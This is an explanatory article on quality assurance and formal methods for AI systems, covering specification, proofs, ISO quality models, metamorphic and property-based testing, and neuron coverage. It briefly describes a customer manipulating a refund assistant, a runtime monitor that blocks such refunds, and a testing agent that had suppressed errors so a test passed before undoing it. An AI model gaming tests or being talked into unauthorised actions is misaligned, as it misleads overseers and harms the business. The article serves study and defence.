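# Software quality assurance and formal methods for AI systems

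## What are quality assurance and formal methods, and why is AI software different?

Software quality assurance is the work of finding out, and showing to others, whether software does what it should. Formal methods use mathematical proof to do part of that work. Engineers developed both for programs that people write line by line. Since about 2010 researchers have also applied them to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data, but much of what made the older methods work does not apply there.

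*The SQA World*, a textbook chapter, defines software quality in two ways: the degree to which software meets its stated requirements, and the degree to which it meets its users' needs and expectations. A program can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Validation checks that the system, and the specification itself, serve the intended use. NASA's *IV&V Overview* phrases the two checks as questions: is the team building the product right, and is it building the right product? Quality assurance includes both checks and the planning around them. Its aim is "adequate confidence that quality is being built into the software", according to a definition that S-Cube's *Software Quality Assurance* takes from SWEBOK, the software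 engineering profession's guide to its body of knowledge.

### A sorting function, tested and then proved

A sorting function receives a list of whole numbers and returns them in ascending order. Its specification consists of a precondition, which must hold before the function runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards (the terms are those of SWEBOK's fourth edition, *swebok v4*). The precondition is that the input is a finite list of whole numbers. The postcondition is that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, and that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy the postcondition.

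A tester might run the function on 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. The test oracle is whatever the tester uses to decide whether an output is right. Sorting has an unusually good oracle, because a few lines of code can check the postcondition for any input. A computer can then run millions of random tests overnight, but these are still a tiny sample, since there are 2³²⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁶) different lists of ten 32-bit integers. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the British computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare wrote that programmers try a reasonably wide variety of cases and, when those work, believe that the program always will.

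A proof closes the gap. Suppose the function sorts by insertion: it goes through the list from left to right and slides each number back to its place among the numbers before it. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that stays true from one step to the next. The invariant here is that after *k* steps, the first *k* numbers are in ascending order and are the same *k* numbers that were there at the start. This is trivially true after one step. If it is true after *k* steps, the next step puts one more number in its place and loses none, so it is true after *k* + 1. At the end, *k* equals the length of the list, and the invariant is then the same as the postcondition. Hoare's notation for such a result is P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. Proving that Q finishes takes a separate argument, which is easy here because there is one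 step per number and each number can slide no further than the start of the list.

The result holds only if the machine and the compiler behave as the proof assumes and the specification states what people want. Everything that must be right for a proof's conclusion to hold is called its trusted base. Forty years on, Hoare (2009) stressed in *Retrospective* that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification. Suppose a clinic uses the same method to sort patient records by urgency, and expects patients of equal urgency to stay in order of arrival. The postcondition does not require this property, called stability, so the clinic's function would pass verification but fail validation. *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) notes that most existing formal proofs of mergesort, a standard sorting method, leave out stability.

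Sorting code in real use is more intricate, and trying to prove it correct can expose unexpected bugs. In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) set out to verify TimSort, the routine in Java's standard library. TimSort finds stretches of the input that are already in order, keeps a stack of their lengths, and merges neighbours. It is meant to maintain an invariant, given in a code comment, that each length on the stack is greater than the next one and greater than the next two together. But the code rechecked only the top three lengths. Given 120, 80, 25, 20, 30, it merges 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45, 30. It then stops because 80 exceeds 45 + 30, although 120 is less than 80 + 45. The programmers had relied on the invariant to decide how much room the stack needs. The researchers built an array of 67,108,864 elements that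 needs 41 places on the stack, where Java had reserved 40, and the sort crashes. The maintainers had responded to an earlier bug report about the same stack by raising one of the limits from 19 to 24, which hid the fault without removing it.

De Gouw and colleagues extended the check to the top four lengths and proved that the repaired routine always finishes and never crashes with an exception, but they did not prove that it sorts. Java's maintainers instead enlarged the stack, without a machine-checked proof. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (2018) gave an input that needs 50 places on the stack, but the new limit was 49.

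The episode bears out another of Hoare's second thoughts. His "basic mistake" in 1969, he wrote in the retrospective, was to set up proof in opposition to testing, when the two support each other. Assurance draws on three kinds of evidence:

- A test shows what the program did in one case.
- A proof covers every case that the specification names.
- A statistical estimate gives a rate with a stated confidence: if 1,000 random inputs from the operational domain (the conditions the system has to work in, and how often each occurs) produce no failure, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such inputs fail.

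Computers now do most of the work of proof. KeY, the tool in the TimSort work, typically finds more than 99% of the steps automatically. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it handles. Many useful tools are sound but incomplete because they use approximations. For example, a tool might track only the range of each variable. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, the tool can correctly work out that *x* − *x* lies between −1 and 1. The result is always 0, but the tool cannot prove that it is below 0.5. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, calls this kind of outcome "don't know". An inconclusive outcome creates extra work, but an unsound verifier does more harm because it can certify a system that has a counterexample, a concrete input on which the system breaks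 the specification.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces both program proof and neural networks to Alan Turing and notes that the two fields then had almost no links until recently. Within two years, Turing wrote a paper on checking a large routine (1949) and another on "unorganized machines", a simple form of neural network. In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) counts the 1949 paper as the first of three that founded program proof. The others are Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), which attached a proposition to every connection in a program's flow and called for a rigorous standard of proof, and a paper by Hoare. Standards for critical software followed. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* lists one for US Navy computers in 1978, industry guidance on validation, verification and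 testing in 1983, and a standard on verification and validation plans for all types of software in 1986. Pulina and Tacchella published an early paper on verifying neural networks in 2010, and many others had followed by the time of *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021). Developers of neural network verifiers have held a yearly competition since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports the latest round.

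### What changes when behaviour comes from data

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes three assumptions behind conventional quality assurance: the same input in the same state gives the same output, the code is the only source of truth about behaviour, and quality comes from testing that code against a specification. The behaviour of a learned system, however, depends on its code, its training data, its weights (the numbers set during training), any prompt, and the environment it runs in.

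The proof about insertion sort could follow the program step by step because a person could state the reason for each step. Nobody writes the rules a neural network follows. Training sets its weights to reduce the error on a set of examples. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. A traditional modeller starts from equations for the flow of ice and writes code to solve them, and verification checks whether the code solves them correctly. A machine-learning team instead trains a network to predict the glacier's speed from ice thickness and friction. The network's outputs can still be compared with known solutions, but it contains no derivation to follow.

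The specification is also partial. No one can write down, in terms of pixel values, when a picture contains a pedestrian, which is why engineers use learning for the task. For most possible pictures, there is therefore no oracle other than asking a person to look. A team can write only fragments of a specification, for instance that the answer should stay the same when the picture gets slightly darker. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, observes that everyday software rarely has a written specification either. For a sorting function, though, someone could write one in two lines.

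Alenezi describes the usual substitute: a fixed evaluation dataset, a list of measures such as accuracy or delay, and a threshold for each. A system may go into service if it meets every threshold. Because the decision is based on a sample, it can be wrong. Alenezi calls the procedure statistically sound at level *δ* if it accepts an unacceptable system with probability at most *δ*. This is a weaker guarantee than the soundness of a verifier, which allows no false approvals.

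Machine learning models can also be sensitive to small changes in their input. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in ways that make a model err, among the faults specific to machine learning. Ordinary programs can also respond sharply to small changes. A tax program may treat an income of 50,000 differently from one of 50,001, but a programmer wrote that threshold, and a tester can try both sides of it. A neural network's thresholds come from training, in a space with thousands of dimensions, and no one has a list of them. Robustness to small changes can nevertheless be specified precisely. In the general form given by *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), whenever the input lies in one set, the output lies in another. For local robustness, the input set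 contains everything within a distance *ε* of one chosen input, and the output class must be the same for every input in the set. This property is precise enough to prove, but it covers only the area around one input and doesn't establish that the class is correct.

Retraining a model invalidates much of the earlier evidence that it works. In a conventional program, programmers can often show that a fix to one function leaves the rest unaffected. Retraining can change all of a model's weights at once, so better accuracy on night-time images may come with new errors on daytime ones, and a proof about the old weights does not cover the new ones. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, also lists test oracles that go out of date as systems keep learning. Even without retraining, a model can perform worse over time as real-world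 conditions diverge from its training data.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software around it usually draws one at random. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence than it was for the sorting function. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will still pass three trials in a row about 73% of the time. Operators can turn off the random draw, which makes the output largely repeatable, though a small rewording of the prompt may still change it.

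These problems do occur, but how much harm they cause in practice is less certain. *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies selected from 3,628 search results. Five focused mainly on inadequate quality assurance, and the largest group, 13, on problems with the models that define quality. These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, so they don't measure how much harm the problems cause. Alenezi acknowledges a similar limit, writing that the literature consists mostly of reviews, interviews and reports from single organisations, which agree on the direction of the change but hardly measure its size.

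### Code, model and system

Splitting an AI system into three layers is useful because the faults and the usual evidence differ between layers. The table uses the example of a shop's customer-service assistant that can issue refunds.

| Layer | What belongs to it | A possible fault | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Data pipelines, numerical libraries, serving software | A price column switches from dollars to cents and nothing crashes | Tests of each part, automatic checks on data, sometimes proof |
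| Trained model | The network and its weights | The model misreads a polite complaint as praise | Scores on data kept out of training, tests of behaviour and robustness, proof for small networks |
| Complete system | The model with its tools, users and monitors | A customer talks the assistant into a refund for an order that never existed | Trials on live traffic, monitoring, records of incidents |

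Most of the system, by volume, is ordinary code. Alenezi repeats an observation by Sculley and colleagues that model code makes up only a small fraction of a machine-learning product. The fault in the table is of a type that Alenezi ranks among the most frequently reported in production, in which data goes wrong upstream and spoils the model's answers without raising an error. Conventional methods, including proof, apply in full to the ordinary code.

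Quality assurance at the model level is mostly statistical, but proof can settle questions that a score cannot. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking software, identifies neural network verification as the only technique it covers that can determine whether any input in a declared set changes a component's output. However, verification remains difficult for networks with more than a few million neurons, and large language models are far larger than that.

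Some faults appear only when the model and the code around it run together. The refund for a non-existent order may happen even though the code has no bug and the model's answers would pass any test of the model alone. Teams therefore also test the system in use. They run a new model on live requests without showing users its answers, then let it serve a small share of users, and keep an older version ready. They can also add a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the assistant's actions and can block them. A monitor that refuses any refund without a matching order needs only a few lines of ordinary code, and its specification is as short as the sorting function's. Engineers can therefore prove the monitor correct, even though they can prove almost nothing about the model.

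## How is the quality of an AI system defined and measured?

People who commission an AI system want many things from it, and they often describe them in words such as "reliable" or "fair" that no test can check directly. Engineers break such words down with a quality model, which is a list of characteristics, each split into parts narrow enough to measure. A team then chooses a measure and a threshold for each part. For speed, the measure might be the time the system takes to answer a live request, with a threshold of two seconds for 99% of requests.

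### The ISO models

ISO/IEC 25010 is a widely used international quality model for all kinds of software. arc42's reference page *ISO/IEC 25059* lists the nine characteristics in the model's 2023 edition: functional suitability (whether the functions meet users' needs), performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability (formerly usability), reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility (formerly portability) and safety. Each has sub-characteristics. Reliability, for example, includes availability and the ability to recover from a failure.

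ISO/IEC 25059, published in June 2023, extends an earlier edition of this model to AI. It changes the description of functional correctness, the degree to which a system gives correct results with the needed precision, by adding that AI systems do not usually give correct results in every case, because developers expect a certain error rate (ISO/IEC, 2023). Programmers look for a bug when a conventional program gives a wrong result, but for an AI system someone has to decide which kinds of errors are acceptable, and how many.

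The standard also adds sub-characteristics for the product itself and for "quality in use", meaning how well the product serves people in its real setting. It lists transparency under both, and societal and ethical risk mitigation under quality in use. The measures below are examples, since the standard itself does not define measures or thresholds.

| Addition | Meaning | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
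| User controllability | A user can step in appropriately and in time | Share of trial users who manage to correct or stop the system within 30 seconds |
| Functional adaptability | The system learns accurately from data or from its earlier actions, and uses what it learned | Days until the error rate returns to its old level after the incoming data change |
| Robustness | The system stays as correct as before under any circumstances | Rise in the error rate when testers add misspellings or delete fields |
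| Transparency | The people concerned get appropriate information about the system | Share of items on an agreed list, such as training data and known limits, that an outside reviewer can find |
| Intervenability | An operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm | Time from alarm to safe state in an unannounced drill |
| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | The system reduces risks to society, such as unfairness or loss of privacy | Largest difference in error rate between groups of users |

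Some of these qualities are hard to measure as defined. A team cannot test a system under "any circumstances", so it has to list the circumstances it will test. ISO/IEC warns that functional adaptability has no simple scale from bad to good, because a system that learns from its own earlier decisions can reinforce a mistake. A companion specification, ISO/IEC 25058, gives guidance on evaluating the individual characteristics (ISO/IEC, 2024). ISO has registered a project to replace it with a document containing a set of measures.

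ISO/IEC 25059 is being revised, and the 2023 edition stays in force until the new one replaces it. According to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European version of the draft, voting ran from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026, and publication is due in July 2027. ISO listed the draft in June 2026 as having closed voting, and by September arc42 was calling it a final draft, which is normally the last stage before publication.

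The draft follows the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 and keeps the amended account of correctness. It adds a model for AI services, meaning the support that users of an AI system receive. This model covers whether results can be traced to users' needs, whether the service can adapt, and whether users can have it customised. The draft also adds environmental sustainability to performance efficiency. It defines sustainability as a state of the ecosystem, which a tester cannot measure directly in software, so a team would need a proxy measure such as the electricity used per thousand requests.

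### What the builder of a model can test

Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, object that the 2023 standard mixes properties of a whole system with properties of the model inside it. Their example is co-existence, the ability of a product to share a computer with other products without harming them. Data scientists who train the model in a separate team or company cannot test co-existence because they don't have the other products. But they can test whether the model stays within a memory or response-time limit that the system's designers derive from the co-existence requirement. Their quality model therefore includes only properties that a developer can test on the "ML component": the trained model, the code that prepares its inputs and any code that converts its outputs.

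To build their list, they took 163 attributes from three ISO standards and two earlier papers, wrote each on a card, and sorted the cards into 80 groups of near-duplicates. Four people then judged whether a developer could test each group's attribute on the component alone. Their initial agreement was moderate: Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, came to 0.54. After discussion they kept 44 groups, which further merging reduced to 30 attributes in seven categories:

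- behaviour analysis
- confidence
- consistency
- continued operation
- maintenance and evolution
- responsible AI
- security and privacy

Whether a property belongs to a component or to the whole system is partly a matter of judgement. The team unanimously treated scalability as a system property, but practitioners often listed it among the properties to test on a model.

The 22 practitioners completed the team's survey in August and September 2025. They gave 128 answers when asked which properties they test or ought to test. Accuracy made up about 19% of the answers, and latency and bias about 6% each. All 22 agreed, 15 of them strongly, with the statement that considering quality attributes reveals more problems, and more varied ones, before a system goes into production. This is weak support for the new model because the survey was small and by invitation, the statement concerned quality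 attributes in general, and nobody counted the problems that the 30 attributes helped to find.

Lewis and colleagues have built the model into MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation), an open-source tool. A developer uses the model's attributes to negotiate requirements with the system's owners, then looks for reusable test code in a catalogue that has at least one example for each attribute. The team plans a user study and a separate model for data quality.

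An older approach lists tests for a team to run instead of properties the system should have. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) contains 28 tests based on Google's experience, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team with six points in each of three groups and one in monitoring scores one. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them. Perhaps the most important test checks that the system computes its inputs the same way in training and in service. It was among the least used, although mismatches had caused production problems for many teams.

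A fixed checklist is quick to apply and makes teams easy to compare. But a point on the checklist shows only that a team runs a test, and the team earns the same points however strict the test's threshold is. A medical system could therefore score well and still miss too many urgent patients. MLTE instead starts from what a particular system needs.

### From "reliable" to numbers

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant that reads patients' messages and marks each as urgent or routine, and its request is simply that "the triage assistant must be reliable". The clinic receives 1,000 messages a day, in English or Spanish, of which about 50 are urgent. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure here, since a program that marked every message as routine would be right 95% of the time. The clinic and its supplier might instead agree on these requirements, with invented but plausible numbers:

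| Part of "reliable" | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The assistant misses at most 2% of urgent messages and marks at most 10% of routine ones as urgent. Two nurses supply the right answers, and a doctor decides where they differ. |
| Subgroups | It misses less than 5% of urgent messages in every group by language, sex and age, and a new version raises no group's figure by 1 percentage point or more. |
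| Robustness | Typing errors raise the share of missed urgent messages by at most 1 percentage point. |
| Repeatability | When testers submit each message five times, at least 99% of messages get the same label every time. |
| Availability and speed | It labels 99.9% of each month's messages within 10 seconds. |
| Intervenability | Staff can send all messages to a manual queue within two minutes, and practise this every three months. |
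| Data quality | At most 1% of records lack an age or a language, no message is in both the training and the test data, and the test data contain at least 400 urgent messages from each group. |

The subgroup limits follow a pattern that Breck and colleagues suggest for release tests. Each slice of the data has an absolute limit on its error and a limit on how much that error can change from the last version.

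Numerical limits let the clinic see what it is agreeing to. Missing 2% of 50 urgent messages a day means missing one patient a day, and a 10% false-alarm rate means that nurses read 95 routine messages early. If one missed patient a day is too many, the clinic can lower the limit on missed messages, which usually causes more false alarms, or have a nurse read all the messages labelled routine by the evening. A quality model cannot determine which option is right, because that depends on how delay affects patients and how many nurses are on duty.

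An assistant can meet the overall limit on missed urgent messages and still fail the requirement in the subgroup row. Suppose the test data contain 1,000 urgent messages and the assistant misses 12, or 1.2%, which is well within the limit. If 900 of the messages are in English and 100 in Spanish, and the assistant misses six in each language, its miss rate is 0.7% for English and 6% for Spanish. The 6% is a rough estimate, since six misses in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 13%. The requirement of 400 urgent messages per group would have ruled out this test set before the assistant was run on it. That requirement is slow to meet, however, since collecting 400 urgent Spanish messages takes 80 days if five arrive each day.

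The clinic could use ready-made measures of data quality. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that ETSI, a European standards body, has published 18 such metrics with formulas. They cover basics such as completeness and duplicates, whether people can use and trace the data, fairness between groups, and privacy. In a trial on a US census dataset, about 31% of men and 11% of women were high earners, and ETSI treats a gap of that size as a warning sign of bias.

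The gap is only a warning sign of a fault, because it may accurately reflect unequal earnings. Similarly, if the clinic's records mark men's messages as urgent more often, the men may be sicker, or the nurses may have taken women's complaints less seriously. The metric has the same value in both cases, but the clinic can investigate by having nurses relabel a sample with the patient's sex removed. The personal details that the clinic needs for its subgroup checks also make patients easier to identify. In the census data, age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some individuals.

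### Do good scores mean fewer failures?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from the travel company Booking.com, which runs hundreds of machine-learning systems. Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, describe how the company rates each system on 25 sub-characteristics, with a gap of 0 (requirement met), 1 (minimum met) or 2 (not met). The score is

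Q = 100 × (1 − sum of the gaps / (2 × 25)).

A system with five large gaps scores 80, whether the gaps are in fairness or code readability. The company compensates for this equal weighting with five maturity levels, each with its own requirements. All five levels require a fairness check and a named owner.

Castelli and colleagues found that the business impact of old systems with low scores had steadily declined, while high-scoring systems kept theirs. This link is partly due to how the score is defined, because it includes whether a system beats a simple baseline and whether an experiment has confirmed its effect. Teams with several machine-learning specialists also had higher scores, so skilled staff may explain both the scores and the business impact. Castelli and colleagues, like Breck and colleagues and Lewis and colleagues, do not compare scores assigned in advance with a count of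 later failures.

An experiment at the same company gives firmer evidence about one item on the list. In trials on live users, the company compared systems in service that had no retraining schedule with simple baselines, and in most cases the baseline did no worse. Because the systems had originally beaten such baselines, they had evidently got worse over time. Castelli and colleagues do not report the same trial for regularly retrained systems, so the experiment does not show how much of the decline retraining prevents.

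Breck and colleagues propose a way to test whether a measure predicts results in use. A team deliberately degrades a model, gives it to a small share of users, and checks whether results in use fall along with the test score. A shop can do this with product recommendations, but a clinic cannot reasonably do it with urgent patients. The clinic could instead run several versions of its assistant on old messages and compare their scores with what later happened to the patients.

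Even a measure that predicts failures well may stop doing so when people are rewarded for improving it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Managers at Booking.com receive monthly reports comparing their systems with the company average, and Castelli and colleagues write that these served as an "implicit leaderboard". They regard this as useful motivation, and scores did rise. But some requirements are easy to meet without improving anything. One is that tests run at least 80% of the code, which a team can achieve with tests that check nothing. Another is that a team has looked for undesired biases and found none, so a superficial search is more likely to pass than a thorough one. These are risks rather than reported cases of cheating, but they make a rising average weak evidence of fewer failures.

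Pairing measures makes such shortcuts harder. The triage assistant could avoid every miss by marking all messages as urgent, but it would then exceed the limit on false alarms. The ML Test Score likewise takes the lowest of four totals, so a team cannot make up for missing monitoring by adding more data tests.

Staff at Booking.com also complained that some thresholds were arbitrary and too strict. Castelli and colleagues replied that the thresholds came from industry practice or from the distribution across the company's own systems. The distribution shows what is unusual at the company, which is not always what is harmful. They also dropped some requirements, adapted others to particular kinds of system, and asked less of experimental systems than of critical ones. To justify the effort, they report that the reviews led the company to remove dozens of systems it had wrongly believed useful,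 and that one team cut its training time from seven hours to less than one.

Supporters can also argue that much of the benefit comes from the questions, regardless of how useful the score is. One Google team told Breck and colleagues that its speech system could not be biased because "we just get vectors of numbers". Breck and colleagues asked whether the team had checked how well the system worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The team agreed that it had not considered this and would look into it.

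## How is AI software tested when the right answer is not known in advance?

The clinic that wants a triage assistant can ask two nurses to label its test messages, but they cannot label a million messages, or the ones that will arrive tomorrow. In some fields even experts struggle to label data. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of program files, which a security professional often cannot classify as malicious or harmless without running them. Testers call it the oracle problem when they can run a system on any input but have no practical way to tell whether the output is right. An international specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, covers the testing of AI systems, but it cannot supply the right answers, so testers look for checks that do not need them.

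### Checking answers against each other

A tester who does not know the correct output for either of two inputs may still know how the two outputs should be related. For example, the sine of π − *x* equals the sine of *x*, so a tester can check a sine routine at any *x* by comparing its outputs for *x* and π − *x*, without knowing the correct value of either. This method is called metamorphic testing, and the known relation is called a metamorphic relation.

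Suppose a classifier names the road sign in a photograph. A tester takes 10,000 unlabelled photographs, records the classifier's answer for each, darkens every picture by 20% and runs the classifier again. If an answer changes from "stop" to "give way", at least one of the two is wrong, because both pictures show the same sign. Pei and colleagues found this kind of error in a network that steers a car. The network correctly turned left for one picture of a road, but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

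The relation can also require the answer to change in a particular way. Suppose the clinic asks a language model how many of 40 messages mention chest pain, and the model answers seven. The tester adds a message that reads "I have had chest pain since this morning" and asks again. The answer should now be eight. If it is still seven, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and the tester knows this without having read the 40 messages. Since a language model's answers vary from run to run, the tester should ask each question several times before concluding that the added message caused the error.

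Metamorphic tests have two weaknesses. First, a program can pass them while giving wrong answers. A classifier that labels every sign "stop" passes the darkness test on all 10,000 photographs. Second, the relation may be false. Nobody can read a sign in a picture that is almost black, and changing a patient's age from 3 to 30 may rightly change how urgent a fever is. A person still has to decide how large a change the relation allows, but only once per relation instead of once per answer.

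Differential testing compares several systems that do the same job. DeepXplore, a tool by Pei and colleagues, starts from an unlabelled input on which several networks agree. It calculates how small changes to the input would affect each network's output, then changes the input step by step until one network disagrees with the rest. The user can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting. Across 15 networks and five datasets, the tool took about a second on an ordinary laptop to find each disagreement.

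If the systems disagree, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong answer. This risk is considerable for models trained on similar data. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on simple questions, with four versions of each. On one question about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but had little trouble with the other three. Comparing the models' answers would still expose such a failure if the wrong answers differed. If most of the models made the same mistake, the few that were right would look suspect.

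### Properties, and an agent that looks for them

A property-based test states something that should hold for every valid input, and a program then generates inputs to look for a counterexample. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues illustrate the method with a sorting function. Their test generates lists of whole numbers and checks that no number in the output is larger than the next. The test does not check the other requirement of sorting, that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

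Programmers use property-based testing less than they could, partly because thinking of good properties takes time and knowledge of the code. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave this job to an AI agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The agent reads a piece of Python code and its documentation, proposes properties that the documentation or the surrounding code supports, writes the tests and runs them. It then considers whether each failure is the fault of the code or the test, and whether each passing test checked anything. In one run, the agent noticed that a test had passed only because it had wrapped the test in code that suppressed errors. It removed that code, and the test then exposed a bug.

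The team ran the agent on 100 Python packages, using Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025. The agent produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56. Checking them all would have taken too long, so the same model scored the reports, and the team drew 50 at random after excluding the lowest-scoring fifth. Two of the researchers judged that 28 of the 50 (56%) described real bugs and that 16 (32%) were also worth sending to the package's maintainers. The share of real bugs among all 984 is probably lower, because the sample left out the reports that looked worst. The human oracle was also uncertain, since the two reviewers agreed only weakly before they discussed their verdicts, with a kappa of 0.31. A stricter scoring scheme worked better as a filter. Of the 21 reports it gave full marks, 18 were valid, and 17 of those were worth reporting.

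One of the bugs was in NumPy, a numerical computing library that much machine-learning software uses. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which has only positive values, sometimes returned negative ones. The code subtracted two nearly equal numbers, which loses most of the accurate digits. The agent found the bug, but its proposed fix was wrong. The researchers wrote another fix, which NumPy's maintainers accepted.

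Another report was about a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, and found years in which the function returned another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code depends on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can say which property is correct. For a later round, they paid three experts to review the most serious findings, which took about an hour per bug, and dropped any that one of them doubted.

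### Simulated scenarios

In a simulation, the tester knows the right outcome because they set up the situation. If a simulator places a pedestrian behind a parked van, a short program can check whether the car stopped in time. The shop with the refund assistant could similarly test it using an invented order database and a second language model playing the customer. After each conversation, a program would check every refund against the orders, as the runtime monitor would, so nobody would need to judge the wording of the replies.

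Simulation results apply to real use only to the extent that the simulated customers behave like real ones, and a tester can easily overlook a trick that a real customer will try. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* lists simulation as one of four families of validation, along with curated datasets, trials in use and expert assessment. These complement each other. For example, a conversation that went wrong in a trial can become a new scenario for the simulator.

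### How thorough is a set of tests?

These methods can generate an unlimited number of tests, so a tester needs to know when the tests are thorough enough. For conventional programs, a common measure is code coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests run. If no test runs the lines that handle an expired credit card, the tests cannot find a bug in those lines.

For a neural network this measure says almost nothing, because the same few lines of code multiply and add numbers for every input. Pei and colleagues found that, for most of the systems they tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code. They proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a unit in the network that computes one number from its inputs, and the measure is

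neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input / all neurons.

The single input that ran all of the code activated less than 10% of the neurons. Neuron coverage is based on the idea that unusual combinations of features cause errors. A network that has seen few red noses might mistake a clown's face for a car, and ordinary test pictures would never activate the neurons for "red" and "nose" together. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so pictures of a red car and a pale nose would cover both neurons without testing the combination.

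Neuron coverage depends on the activation threshold above which a neuron counts as covered. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-neuron network in which the same input covers 67% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

Pei and colleagues reported that DeepXplore's inputs reached about a third more neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs, and that retraining on DeepXplore's inputs raised accuracy by up to 3%. But DeepXplore searches for disagreements and coverage at the same time, so these results do not show which search found the errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the search for errors, rather than for coverage, was probably responsible.

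Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, examined 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 and made the other 75 by retraining these on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with estimated robustness, meaning how far an input must change before the model's answer changes. This result compares networks and provides little evidence about whether one set of tests is better than another, because every model trained on a given dataset was tested on the same images. Their second result is more relevant to testing. When they added adversarial examples and retrained, larger gains in coverage did not go with larger gains in robustness.

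Harel-Canada and colleagues compared 2,095 test suites for eight networks, with over 200,000 images in all. They produced the suites by modifying two standard methods of generating adversarial examples so that the examples would also activate more neurons. They calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the share of inputs that made the network err. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, since 44 of the 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness were negative. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication of Yan, Tao and colleagues' *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), likewise found that searching directly for errors uncovers more of them than searching for coverage.

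This is strong evidence against generating tests simply to raise neuron coverage, but it is narrow because nearly all of these studies count adversarial examples as the faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that developers also worry about other faults, such as mistakes in the training code or badly chosen training settings, and that researchers have hardly evaluated coverage on these.

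Newer coverage measures also have problems. Kim and colleagues examined one from 2023, based on how widely neurons' outputs vary, whose score can fall when tests are added. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's designers dealt with this by ignoring any test that does not raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test pictures 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

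No single measure has replaced neuron coverage. Some alternatives measure how much the network's internal activity on a test differs from its activity on the training data. Others measure how well the tests cover the variety of possible inputs, without using the network's internals. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl recommend this second approach as a complement in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. Using one such method, which sorts pictures into clusters, Kim and colleagues found that 40 pictures could represent a standard test set of 10,000. This reduces the work when people have to label the pictures, but 40 pictures are too few to measure an error rate of 1%.

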